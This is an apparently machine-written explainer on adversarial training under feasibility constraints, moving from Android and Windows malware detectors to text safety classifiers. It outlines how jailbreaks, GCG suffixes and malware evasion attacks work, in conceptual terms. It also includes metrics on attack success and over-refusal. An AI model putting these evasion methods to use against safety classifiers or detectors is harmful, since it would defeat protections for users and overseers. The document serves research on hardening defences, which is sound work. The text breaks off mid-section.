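# Feasibility constraints in adversarial training: from malware detectors to text safety classifiers

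## What do problem space, gradient attack and adversarial training mean?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. A developer attacks the model, collects the altered inputs it gets wrong, and trains the model on them with their correct labels. Most early research dealt with images, but the method matters at least as much for filters, such as programs that separate malware from ordinary software or spam from ordinary mail, because people have an ongoing reason to evade them.

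Security researchers call that evasion. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an evasion attack as one that modifies an input to an already trained model so that the prediction changes to one the attacker chose. The modified input is called an adversarial example. Some of the early cases, in 2004, involved spam filters. Chatbots have since led to a newer kind of filter, the safety classifier, which labels prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. It has to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to obtain an answer that the system should block.

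Malware researchers found that a detector trained on attacks computed from its own derivatives can remain vulnerable to people who modify real, working programs, and that training only on modifications that keep the program working can remove this vulnerability. It is unclear whether a text safety classifier would similarly gain robustness from training on fluent attacks that keep their meaning, and whether training on computed attacks would fail to provide it.

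### Problem space and feature space

Attackers have to produce actual files and messages, but models compute with numbers that represent them. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes the problem space $\mathcal{Z}$, which contains the real objects of a domain, from the feature space $\mathcal{X}$, which contains the lists of numbers that represent those objects. A feature mapping $\varphi$ converts each object $z$ into its representation $x = \varphi(z)$.

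DREBIN, a well-known malware detector, represents an Android app as a long row of ones and zeros, each showing whether the app contains a certain component, such as a permission or a web address. A language model splits a sentence such as "The parcel arrives on Monday" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers.

The mapping is easy to compute but hard to reverse. To change one zero in the app's row to a one, an attacker must add code that contains the corresponding component, and that code may need valid parameters and imported libraries, which switch on other features as well. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features. For the sentence, the obstacle is that the vocabulary is finite, so its embeddings are isolated points and a slightly shifted embedding usually matches no token. Images are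 much easier because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

A feasible modification is a change that produces a real object that still serves the attacker's purpose. When the object is text, the change is called a feasible edit. Feasibility involves a set of formal constraints for programs and the measurement of fluency and meaning for text, both of which need separate treatment.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

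The standard formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[M_{\theta}(x,y)\big], \qquad \text{with} \quad M_{\theta}(x,y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The right-hand part of the formula is the inner problem, which the attack solves. Here $x$ is an input in numerical form, $y$ is its correct label, and the perturbation $\delta$ is a change to the input. The perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change that the attack may consider. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The inner maximum $M_{\theta}(x,y)$ is therefore the highest loss that any allowed change can produce. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average of this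 worst-case loss over examples drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Training solves the outer problem, which is to find the $\theta$ that makes this average as small as possible.

Feasibility constraints determine which perturbations belong to $\mathcal{S}$. Mądry and colleagues let every pixel change by up to a small fixed amount. Adding $\delta$ to a program or a sentence makes little sense, so in those domains one can replace $x+\delta$ with $\varphi(z')$, where $z'$ is any object the attacker could make from the original $z$. *MIXAT* (2025), a paper on training chat models, uses one formula with several perturbation sets for the same prompt: all its rephrasings, the prompt followed by any string of a given number of tokens, or all points within a certain distance of its embeddings.

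If the loss is small for every member of $\mathcal{S}$, no allowed attack can succeed. This guarantee covers only inputs in $\mathcal{S}$, and relying on it requires having found the worst case. Mądry and colleagues had reasonable evidence that they came close, because they restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached nearly the same loss every time. But their evidence concerns pixels, which vary continuously. Text is discrete, and an attack that finds no damaging sentence may have searched badly.

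### Gradient attacks and reinforcement-learning attackers

A gradient attack uses the model's derivatives. For each number in the input, the derivative measures how fast the loss rises as that number rises, and the gradient collects these derivatives into one direction. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps, and after each one it moves the point back into the perturbation set if it has left. These attacks require access to the model's internals, which NIST calls the white-box setting. Against text, an attack can shift the embeddings directly or use the gradient to choose between real tokens. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) does the latter. It builds a suffix to a prompt, token by token, to make a harmful answer more likely, and its objective does not reward suffixes that read like natural language.

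A reinforcement learning (RL) attacker learns by trial and error. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) defines the parts of this process for malware. The state is the current version of the object. An action is one modification from a fixed repertoire. The reward is 1 if the detector mislabels the object before the attacker runs out of steps, and 0 otherwise. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training shifts it towards actions that have led to reward. For text, the state would be the current message and an action might replace a phrase. If the repertoire contains only feasible modifications, the attacker never leaves the set of real objects, whereas a gradient step may land outside it and need correcting. The attacker also needs only the target's outputs. RL training commonly uses gradients too, but these are derivatives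 with respect to the attacker's own parameters and don't require access to the target's internals.

### A spam filter with four words

*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) gives SpamAssassin and SpamBayes as real examples of linear filters over words. A tiny hypothetical filter of this kind counts four words, multiplies each count by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 2.5. A score above zero means spam. The example message is "Win a free prize today".

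| | Weight | Original count | After a gradient step | After a rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| prize | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| cost | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| meeting | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **1.5** | **−4.5** | **−0.5** |

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) points out that the gradient of a linear filter's score is the list of weights. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts a multiple of the weights, here one half, from the word counts. The new point scores −4.5 and passes easily, but no message can match it because "free" would have to appear −0.5 times.

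A spammer who still wants to offer a free prize can write "Win a prize today at no cost", which scores −0.5 and also passes. This message lies at a different point in feature space, however, because rewording the offer raised the count of "cost" by one, even though the gradient pointed toward lowering it. The count of "cost" is a simple example of a side-effect feature.

The difference also affects training. Suppose the filter's owner labels one of the two points as spam and applies the perceptron rule, adding 0.2 times the missed example's counts to the weights and 0.2 to the constant. Training on the rewritten message raises its score from −0.5 to 0.1, so the filter now catches it. Training on the gradient's point raises the rewritten message's score only to −0.3, so it still passes. Two more updates on that point would let the filter catch the message, but the whole gain comes from the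 constant, which raises the score of every message, including wanted mail. This example illustrates a mechanism, and other weights could make the gap smaller or larger.

Gradient attacks can, however, respect feasibility constraints. Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors that identify malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Removing a keyword can corrupt a file, while adding one is easy, so their gradient attack only added keywords. It still evaded a linear detector almost every time after 5 to 10 additions.

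### Perturbation set, search method and training loop

That PDF attack combined a gradient search with a constrained perturbation set. This matters because the question about safety classifiers also combines three choices that an experimenter could make separately.

The perturbation set defines which inputs count as attacks, which may be shifted embeddings, arbitrary token strings, or fluent edits with the same meaning. The search method is the procedure for finding a damaging member of that set. Besides gradients and reinforcement learning, attacks can use greedy search, which repeatedly makes the single change that helps most, or fixed rewrites, which apply a preset kind of rewording without using information from the target. Long texts need some search because they have too many altered versions to test them all. A text with $W$ words and $T$ substitutes for each has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered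 versions, or about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ for 20 words and 5 substitutes.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, complain that papers proposing a new search method often change the perturbation set too, so nobody can tell which change raised the success rate. In their own experiment, the perturbation set mattered much more than the search. They attacked BERT, a language model, which they had trained to judge whether Yelp reviews were positive. The same greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of reviews when substitute words had to pass a strict set of similarity tests, and on 93.2% with a different source of synonyms and looser tests. Within the strict perturbation set, the success rates of ten search methods ranged only from 29.9% to 47.2%, and the weakest method took the words in random order.

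The training loop determines when attacks are generated. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) uses "adversarial training" only for a loop that keeps generating new attacks against the changing model, and "adversarial retraining" when the developer generates them once. Many papers use the first term for both, so it is worth checking which loop they ran. The choice may affect robustness, as results in *MIXAT* suggest. Its method trains on persuasive paraphrases whose embeddings are also shifted. When the attacks were renewed during training, at least one of several test attacks succeeded on 12.5% of harmful requests to the chat model Zephyr-7B and on 25% of those to Llama3-8B. When all the training attacks were generated from the original model, before adversarial training, the rates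 were 25% and 52.5%. The test had 40 requests, so the difference for Zephyr is only five requests, but the rate was higher for both models.

Suppose one model is trained on a fixed set of gradient-built suffixes, and another is trained against an RL attacker that writes fluent prompts and improves every round. If the second model proves more robust, the reason may be the fluency of the prompts, the use of reinforcement learning, or the fact that the attacks were updated each round. Only experiments that vary one of these factors and hold the other two constant can show which one mattered.

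### Safety classifiers and trained refusals

A chatbot's developer can train the chat model to refuse harmful requests, or add a separate safety classifier that checks the model's inputs or outputs. NIST lists the first as a protection applied in training and the second as one applied at deployment. It warns that classifiers can also be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the models they protect.

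The min-max formula applies almost unchanged to a safety classifier, because each input has one correct label. A chat model can give endless different answers, so *MIXAT* and similar methods use a loss with several parts. This loss makes harmful answers to attacked prompts less likely and safe ones more likely, while keeping ordinary answers as they were. An attacker only has to change the label to fool a classifier, but gains nothing if the chat model can't make sense of the prompt that gets through. Much of the published evidence on text, including *MIXAT*, concerns models trained to refuse, so it is only indirect evidence about safety classifiers.

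### Metrics

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal. It is easy to check whether a classifier gave the wrong label, but with a chat model somebody has to judge the answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. The success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. In many of the supposed successes on one chat model, the model had only translated the request back into English.

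The attack success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Papers commonly count an attack on a request as successful if any one of $K$ attempts works. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$, so an attack that works 1% of the time reaches about 60% after 90 attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions drawn from such rates rest on comparisons of unlike things. Rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

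Researchers often report a classifier's clean accuracy, which is the share of unmodified inputs it labels correctly, and its robust accuracy, which is the share of attacked inputs it still labels correctly. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 of 100 harmful prompts, and an attack then makes it miss 30 of those 90. Its clean accuracy on these prompts is 90% and its robust accuracy is 60%. The attack success rate is 33% if only the 90 recognised prompts count as attempts, or 40% if all 100 count and the ten it had already missed are treated as successes.

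A held-out attack is one that the developer uses for testing but not for training. It shows whether the model can resist attacks it wasn't trained on. Over-refusal means blocking or refusing harmless requests. It has to be measured separately from robustness, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect robustness score. *MIXAT* checks for it with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests. Llama3-8B complied with 98% of these before adversarial training and 40% afterwards.

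## What must a modified program satisfy to count as a real attack?

A change to malware that is meant to fool a detector is useless if it makes the program crash on opening, if an analyst spots it at once, or if a routine clean-up step removes it before the detector reads the file. Pierazzi and colleagues formally defined these requirements in a 2020 conference paper and published an extended journal version in 2025, with Jacopo Cortellazzi as first author.

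### The inverse feature-mapping problem

A gradient attack can find a point $x+\delta$ that fools the detector, but building a program with exactly those features is difficult for two reasons. Many different programs share one feature vector, since DREBIN records whether a component is present but not how the rest of the code uses it. Many other vectors correspond to no program, such as one with a function switched on and the library it depends on switched off. The feature mapping $\varphi$ is therefore neither injective nor surjective. Security researchers call the resulting difficulty the inverse feature-mapping problem.

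How much this hampers an attacker depends on whether $\varphi$ is differentiable. The internal features of an image classifier change smoothly with the pixels, so an attacker can carry the gradient back through $\varphi$ to find which pixels to alter. Pierazzi and colleagues also class $\varphi$ as differentiable for text with word embeddings as its features. This approach usually doesn't work for software, because a component is either in the program or not. The attacker has to alter the program, compute the new features and check how the score changed.

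### Four constraints

A transformation $T$ turns one object into another, and a sequence $\mathbf{T} = T_n \circ \dots \circ T_1$ applies several of them in order. An attack on $z$ is a sequence that makes the model give $\mathbf{T}(z)$ the label the attacker wants. The sequence must also satisfy a set of constraints $\Gamma = \{\mathcal{T}, \Upsilon, \Pi, \Lambda\}$, which Pierazzi and colleagues expect anyone proposing an attack to state in advance.

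The available transformations, $\mathcal{T}$, are the changes the attacker can make automatically. For an image, they might be any changes that keep each pixel value a whole number from 0 to 255. Attacks on malware detectors often allow only additions, as the keyword attack on PDF detectors did. This constraint depends on the attacker's tools as much as on the program, so a better tool can loosen it.

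Preserved semantics, $\Upsilon$, means that the altered program still does what the original did. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs. If one could, it would also settle whether any given program ever stops running, which is a problem that no algorithm can solve. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define equivalence through a suite of automated tests:

$$[\![z]\!]^{\tau} = [\![\mathbf{T}(z)]\!]^{\tau} \quad \text{for every test } \tau \in \Upsilon$$

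The brackets stand for the program's behaviour during test $\tau$. One earlier attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, for instance, opened each altered file in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, and checked that the malicious network activity still occurred. Attackers can also try to preserve behaviour by construction, using only transformations that should be unable to change it.

Plausibility, $\Pi$, requires that an altered input look normal to people. An altered image should look like an ordinary image, and altered source code should look as though a programmer wrote it. The definition represents this as a set of checks $\pi$ that must all return 1, but they are hard to automate. Researchers evaluated one attack, which disguises who wrote a piece of source code, by asking programmers whether the result looked suspicious.

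Robustness to preprocessing, $\Lambda$, requires an attack to survive clean-up operations that involve no machine learning, such as compressing an image or deleting code that never runs. Formally, $A(\mathbf{T}(z)) = \mathbf{T}(z)$ for every operation $A$ in $\Lambda$, so cleaning must leave the altered object unchanged. This is stricter than an attacker needs, since an attack would also succeed if cleaning changed the object but the label stayed wrong. An earlier Android attack shows why this constraint is needed in addition to preserved semantics. It only added entries to the app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions. The app behaved as before, but a simple program could find and remove the unused permissions, which would undo the evasion.

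The abstract of the extended version keeps three of the four names and replaces "robustness to preprocessing" with "absent artifacts". The 2020 paper already used "artifacts" for traces that an alteration leaves behind. The two ideas overlap, but a trace can survive all preprocessing and still reveal the attack. For example, one earlier attack on Windows detectors redirected function calls using a technique common among malware authors, and a scanner could flag that technique without removing anything.

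All these constraints limit which feature vectors an attacker can reach. Pierazzi and colleagues write $\Omega$ for the limits expressible in terms of features. If the attacker can only add code, for instance, a 1 in DREBIN's feature vector can never become a 0. $\Gamma$ is at least as strict as $\Omega$ and usually stricter, because the features don't capture every requirement. For example, an app might have to stay close to the usual file size even though the detector does not measure size.

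### Side-effect features

Because of this difference, a real program rarely lands on the point that the attacker computed. It lands at

$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $\delta$ is the intended change and $\eta$ is the vector of side-effect features.

A hypothetical detector checks an app for five features: whether it sends text messages, starts when the phone starts, has a calendar screen, asks for permission to read the user's calendar, and contains a date library. The weights, in that order, are $(2,\ 1,\ -2.5,\ 1.5,\ -0.5)$, the constant is $-1$, and a score above zero means malware. A malicious app with only the first two features has the vector $x = (1,1,0,0,0)$ and scores 2.

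The attacker can only add code, and the calendar screen has the most negative weight. The intended change is therefore $\delta = (0,0,1,0,0)$, which would bring the score down to $-0.5$. But the calendar screen that the attacker has at hand displays the user's appointments, so it works only with the permission and the date library:

$$x + \delta + \eta = (1,1,0,0,0) + (0,0,1,0,0) + (0,0,0,1,1) = (1,1,1,1,1)$$

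This app scores 0.5, and the detector catches it. A simpler screen that shows only the dates of the month would need the library but not the permission. Its side-effect vector is $(0,0,0,0,1)$ and the app scores $-1$, which is lower than the attacker had planned. Side-effect features can raise or lower the score because they come from the requirements of a working program, which are unrelated to the direction of the gradient. They also depend on the program that receives the addition. If the malware already contained the date library, the simpler screen would have no side effects.

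Adding features can't push this app's score below $-1$, because only two features have negative weights and the second version already switches on both. Pierazzi and colleagues point out more generally that a real object can at best match the strongest attack in feature space under $\Omega$. If the attacker aims for a weaker attack, such as the $-0.5$ here, the side effects may raise or lower the score. In most software, the attacker can't calculate these effects beforehand because nobody can write $\Gamma$ as a formula over features.

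### Two theorems about when an attack exists

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that one condition is necessary for a problem-space attack to exist and another is sufficient. Both conditions use a function $f_t$ that is negative exactly when the model assigns the attacker's target label $t$. In the calendar example, where the target label is "harmless", the malware score can serve as $f_t$.

The necessary condition is that an attack exists in feature space under $\Omega$:

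$$\exists\, \delta \models \Omega: \quad f_t(x+\delta) < 0$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". The condition is necessary because any real attack changes the features by some total amount, including side effects, and this total change is a successful feature-space attack. It satisfies $\Omega$ because the altered object satisfies $\Gamma$, and $\Omega$ contains only limits that follow from $\Gamma$.

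If defenders rule out every feature-space attack under $\Omega$, the theorem implies that they have also ruled out every real one. In a monotonic classifier, an additional feature can raise the malware score but never lower it, so an attacker who can only add code has no feature-space attack on malware that the detector already recognises. In a study of Windows malware that Pierazzi and colleagues cite, however, this protection reduced the detection rate by 13% on average and came with frequent false alarms. Pierazzi and colleagues also left open whether an attacker could get past a monotonic detector by starting with a harmless app and adding a small amount of malicious code.

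The reverse reading also requires $\Omega$ to include every feature vector that a real modification can produce, a requirement that matters for adversarial training in general. Researchers who work in feature space often cap the number of features an attacker may change, and the Android attack on the manifest had a cap of 20. If one working addition switches on 50 features, a modified version of that app may still evade the detector even when no attack within the cap succeeds.

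The sufficient condition has two parts. A feature-space attack must exist, and the attacker must know how to realise every allowed change exactly:

$$\forall\, \delta \models \Omega \quad \exists\, \mathbf{T}: \quad \mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma \ \text{ and } \ \varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x+\delta$$

The attacker can then apply the sequence of transformations that produces the successful $\delta$, one feature at a time if necessary. Images come close to this ideal because their pixels are independent. The condition also requires the attacker to know the transformations, since an attacker can't use one that nobody has discovered.

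The calendar detector also shows that neither condition is both necessary and sufficient. Suppose the attacker has only the appointment screen and the date library. A feature-space attack exists, with a score of $-0.5$, but adding the library alone gives 1.5 and adding the screen gives 0.5, so no real app evades the detector. Now suppose the simpler screen is available too. No working app has the vector $(1,1,1,0,0)$, so the second part of the sufficient condition fails, yet the attack succeeds. For most software, the two conditions don't settle whether an attack exists, and only a search can. If the attacker can set some of the features exactly, a corollary narrows the search somewhat, because it is enough to look for an attack among those features and treat them like pixels.

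### The Android experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues then tested whether such a search succeeds on real apps. They collected about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malware. They took the labels from VirusTotal, which runs each file through many commercial scanners. They counted an app as malware if at least four scanners flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they discarded apps flagged by one to three.

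They attacked DREBIN, a linear detector, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of it. A linear detector often relies heavily on a few features, and an attacker who changes those features can evade it. Sec-SVM caps the size of each weight, so the attacker has to change many more features to achieve the same effect. They trained both detectors on a random 66% of the apps. They did not split the apps by date because detectors also get worse as malware evolves, and they wanted to measure the effect of the attack alone. They assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector.

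The test set contained 5,952 malicious apps. Before the attack, DREBIN missed 10% of them and Sec-SVM, its hardened version, missed 31%, though part of the difference came from the researchers' own implementation, which trained less well than the standard one. The attack then added code from harmless apps to the malware that each detector had recognised (5,330 apps for DREBIN and 4,108 for Sec-SVM). In one setting it stopped as soon as the label changed, while in a more demanding one it continued until the detector scored the malware as safe as a typical harmless app.

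Every altered app that the tools managed to produce evaded the detector, in all four combinations of detector and setting. The success rate of 100% leaves out the apps on which the program-analysis software failed with an error. The share it processed without error was as follows:

| Detector | Stop when the label changes | Continue to a typical harmless score |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 89.5% | 85.0% |
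| Sec-SVM | 80.4% | 73.3% |

Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the errors to bugs in a research prototype. Leaving the errors out is reasonable if the question is whether evasion is possible in principle, since a bug in one tool does not protect a detector. But for an attacker who had to use that tool, each error would be a failed attempt, and the percentages in the table would be the actual success rates. The errors also became more common as the attack had to change more. The excluded apps may therefore include a disproportionate number of the hardest to disguise, and some might not have evaded detection even with better software.

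Even 73.3% is a poor result for a detector designed to resist evasion. Sec-SVM forced the attack to change more features, more than 50 on average, but this hardly hindered the attack because a single piece of working code brings many features with it. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little from those that evaded DREBIN in measures such as size, and most stayed within the normal range for harmless apps. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates the hardened detector's robustness. The attacker's effort depends on how many pieces of code the attack has to add, and the attack took less than two minutes for most apps.

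For the extended version, Pierazzi and colleagues used about 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018 and again found it practical to evade both a leading detector and its hardened version. They also added experiments with adversarial training.

### Did the altered apps still work?

The 100% figure also depends on what counts as preserved semantics. Pierazzi and colleagues designed their additions to keep the malware's behaviour the same, and they installed and launched each altered app on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. They call this a smoke test, a quick check that nothing is badly broken, and acknowledge that it could not explore every path through an app.

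Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) write in *DroidBreaker* that such tests have led researchers to overestimate success rates considerably. Malicious code often runs invisibly in the background, so an app can install and open normally after losing the function that made it malware. They class the 2020 attack among those that seldom leave an app fully functional. In their account, it adds so much code, inserting entire components with all their dependencies, that the resulting app often breaks or fails to build.

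The formal definition can accommodate this criticism. Scano and colleagues run the original and altered apps and compare their logs and API calls (requests to the operating system), which in effect enlarges the test suite $\Upsilon$. Each additional test can only remove apps from the set of valid attacks, so stricter tests can lower the success rate of a given collection of altered apps but can't raise it. The tests are still needed when behaviour is argued to be safe by construction, because that argument holds only if the software implements the design correctly.

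This criticism calls for some caution, because Scano and colleagues present it alongside a competing attack that does well on their test, and because comparing recorded behaviour covers only the parts of an app that ran during the comparison. Still, evasion remained possible under stricter testing. Their attack, which makes smaller changes with fewer side effects, achieved high evasion rates against four detectors that use different kinds of features. It also roughly halved the number of detections by commercial scanners on VirusTotal.

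### Gradient attacks in the problem space

Like the keyword attack on PDF detectors, the Android attack used gradients and produced real files. It used DREBIN's weights, which are also its gradient, to choose which pieces of working code to add.

Pierazzi and colleagues call this a gradient-driven search. A problem-driven search starts with random changes to the object and uses the model's responses to learn which ones work. Genetic programming, for example, keeps the most successful variants and recombines them. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues hardened a malware detector with a reinforcement-learning attacker that is closer to this second kind. Some attacks combine the two. Both kinds of search can respect the same four constraints, but they differ in how many resources they need and how much the attacker has to know about the model.

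The 2020 attack had to rely on an approximate inverse of the feature mapping and a greedy search. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano and colleagues report a way to encode the available modifications, including their side-effect features, so that gradient descent can optimise a problem-space attack end to end. The missing derivative in $\varphi$ is therefore less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2020, at least for modifications that someone can list in advance. Their framework also includes attacks that work without access to the detector's internals.

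A detector's developer has that access and could use gradients to find feasible modifications for training. So if a detector trained on computed feature vectors is still vulnerable to real malware, the problem may be that the attack was free to choose infeasible vectors. Replacing the gradient with reinforcement learning would not by itself fix that.

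## What happened when a malware detector was trained only on feasible modifications?

To train a detector on feasible modifications, a developer needs an attacker that can find thousands of them. Several research groups have built such attackers using reinforcement learning.

### Early RL attackers on malware

Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to alter Windows malware until a detector labelled it harmless. The agent could make up to ten changes to each file, and its only feedback was the detector's label. It succeeded with 24% of files in a general malware collection, compared with 23% for random choices among the same changes. When the researchers retrained the detector on 1,543 evasive ransomware files, the agent's success rate on new ransomware fell from 12% to 8%. They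 reported that only eight of the ten altered files they checked ran properly, although the changes were designed not to break the files. They also reported that the editing software left recognisable marks in the files, so the retrained detector may have learned to detect those marks instead of the malware.

Later agents did better. *MERLIN* (2022) reports success rates of 67%, 98% and 100% against three research detectors. Against a commercial antivirus, one learning algorithm reached 30% and another 70%.

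### A detector that reads sandbox reports

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues presented their training method, AutoRobust, at the security conference RAID in 2024. An industrial partner supplied the target model, which is one component of a well-known commercial antivirus. A sandbox runs each program and records what it does, and the model classifies the resulting report rather than the program file. Malware authors often compress or encrypt their files to hide the code, but some of the program's behaviour is still visible when it runs.

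The report is structured text made up of 13 lists, with entries such as file paths, commands and the names of Windows functions. An average report has about 1,000 entries and 70,000 characters. The model accepts reports of any length and converts the text into numbers itself, so nobody has to choose the features by hand. The whole model is differentiable, which makes gradient-based adversarial training possible.

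The researchers ran 26,200 programs for 150 seconds each. The 8,600 harmless ones came from Chocolatey, a community catalogue of Windows software. The 17,600 malicious ones came from only three malware families, virlock, vobfus and shipup. For safety, the researchers did not let the malware connect to the internet, so they chose families that behave maliciously even without a connection. A detector in daily use has to deal with far more variety than these three families provide.

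### The permitted changes

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues then decided which changes an attacker could make to each list without breaking the malware:

| Lists in the report | Add an entry | Replace an entry | Remove an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files (all, read, written, deleted) | yes | yes | no |
| Registry keys, which store Windows settings (all, read, written, deleted) | yes | yes | no |
| Executed commands | yes | yes | no |
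| Windows functions that the program looked up | yes | no | no |
| Mutexes, which are named locks that coordinate running programs | yes | yes | no |
| Services (created, started) | yes | yes | no |

The rules allow additions everywhere because a program can always do something extra, such as open another file. It can usually also work with a different file name, but a different Windows function might not do what the malware needs. Removing an entry would mean the program no longer does something it did before. The researchers considered this impossible without rewriting the source code, which they excluded from their threat model. This exclusion is debatable because they name malware coders among the attackers, and people who write malware have its source code.

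Some entries depend on each other. If malware writes a file and later runs it, the file's name appears in several lists. AutoRobust therefore searches the whole report after each replacement and makes the same change wherever the old name occurs. Without this step, the altered report would describe a program that tries to run a file it never created.

These rules mainly enforce preserved semantics, one of the four constraints on real attacks, and do little to enforce plausibility. One altered report printed in the paper contains a file path with more than 50 folders named after unrelated English words. A program might well keep working with such a path, but an analyst would notice it immediately. AutoRobust therefore provides evidence about training on changes that preserve function, but much less about training on changes that must also look natural.

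### The agent

At each step the agent chooses an action, which of the 13 lists to change, and how to write any replacement. It can add an entry, replace the next entry in the list, or replace the entry that currently has the most influence on the detector. Replacements can use random characters, English words, words that are common in harmless reports, or a mixture. If the agent picks a forbidden combination, such as replacing a Windows function, nothing happens.

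To identify the entry that matters most, AutoRobust uses an explanation tool built for this type of model. The tool searches for a small part of the report that the model classifies nearly the same way as the whole.

The agent also sees 32 numbers from one of the model's last layers, and it earns a reward whenever the score for the correct label falls. Most outside attackers would have neither the tool nor these numbers, but a developer hardening their own model has both, and a stronger attacker makes the training more demanding.

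### Fifteen rounds and a fresh attacker

Each round begins with a new, untrained agent. It works through malicious reports one at a time, changing each until the detector mislabels it or the agent has used its budget of 1,000 or 2,000 changes. AutoRobust then adds the altered reports to the training data with their correct labels and trains the detector for one pass on a mixture of original and altered reports. AutoRobust repeats this process 15 times. In some rounds, the model that distinguishes malware families became less accurate on unmodified reports, apparently because it was forgetting them. Changing the ratio of original to altered reports largely fixed this.

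The researchers start with a new agent every time because the previous one often fails against the retrained detector. That failure may only mean that the detector has learned to recognize that agent's strategy, and a new agent with the same permitted changes can learn a different one. For the same reason, the researchers test robustness by training one more agent, for longer, and using reports that neither the detector nor any agent has seen, rather than relying on the detector's accuracy on the last agent's altered reports.

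*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with three of the same authors, applied the 15-round loop to seven Android malware detectors. Attackers that kept a fixed strategy evaded the hardened detectors in only 0.1% of attempts on average, while attackers with full access to the hardened detectors succeeded in 9.9%. This suggests that testing against a fixed attacker can make a detector look much more robust than it is. The test periods differed somewhat, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

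### Results

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues compared AutoRobust with gradient-based adversarial training and with no adversarial training, both for a model that separates malware from harmless programs and for one that identifies the malware family.

| Model's task | Adversarial training | Attack success, 1,000 changes | Attack success, 2,000 changes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or harmless | None | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
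| Malware or harmless | Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Malware or harmless | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |
| Malware family | None | 100% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Malware family | Gradient-based | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Malware family | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.8% |

The budgets are generous, since 1,000 changes are enough to replace or double an average report. Models without adversarial training often failed after as few as ten changes. Gradient-based training helped the first model by 1.6 percentage points at the smaller budget and 8.4 at the larger, but hardly helped the second. AutoRobust removed nearly all the successful attacks. The researchers write that the final success rate was always 0, but their table lists rates of 1.6% and 0.5% at the larger budget.

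Clean accuracy didn't fall, but it counts missed malware and false alarms together, so false alarms may still have become more common. In *REPLICANT*, the hardened Android detectors did worse than the originals at first. McFadden and colleagues compared them using the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In the first month of testing, the hardened detectors averaged 74.8 out of 100 and the originals 80.4. Over three years, as the apps changed and every detector got much worse, the hardened ones averaged 29.5 and the originals 26.7.

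The explanation tool suggests that the malware detector at first relied heavily on file entries, which an attacker can rename freely. Over the 15 rounds of AutoRobust, files became less important, while registry keys, commands and Windows functions became more important. The model for malware families came to rely most on Windows functions, the only entries that the agent could not replace. These changes are consistent with training pushing a model towards evidence that the attacker can't alter.

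It also bears on Anderson and colleagues' warning that a detector may learn to recognise the editing tool. AutoRobust's random strings and dictionary words could leave similar traces, and the final attacker writes its replacements in the same four ways, so the test can't rule out that the detector learned to recognise those traces. But if it had mainly learned to spot strange file names, files would probably have remained prominent in the explanations.

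### p-robustness

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also offer a theorem that relates a model's robustness to the result of an attack. The attacker receives a reward of 1 for evasion and 0 for failure. Under the theorem, a model is robust with probability $p$ against a given list of changes if and only if the best possible attack policy $\pi^*$ has an expected reward of $1-p$.

The proof is short. When every reward is 0 or 1, the average reward is the share of attempts that succeed. If $R(\pi)$ denotes this share for a policy $\pi$, then $p = 1 - R(\pi^*)$. The theorem holds for any type of model and any permitted changes that keep the program working.

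The difficulty is that nobody knows $\pi^*$. An experimenter has a trained agent with some policy $\pi$, which can at best equal the optimal one:

$$R(\pi) \le R(\pi^*) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad 1 - R(\pi) \ge p$$

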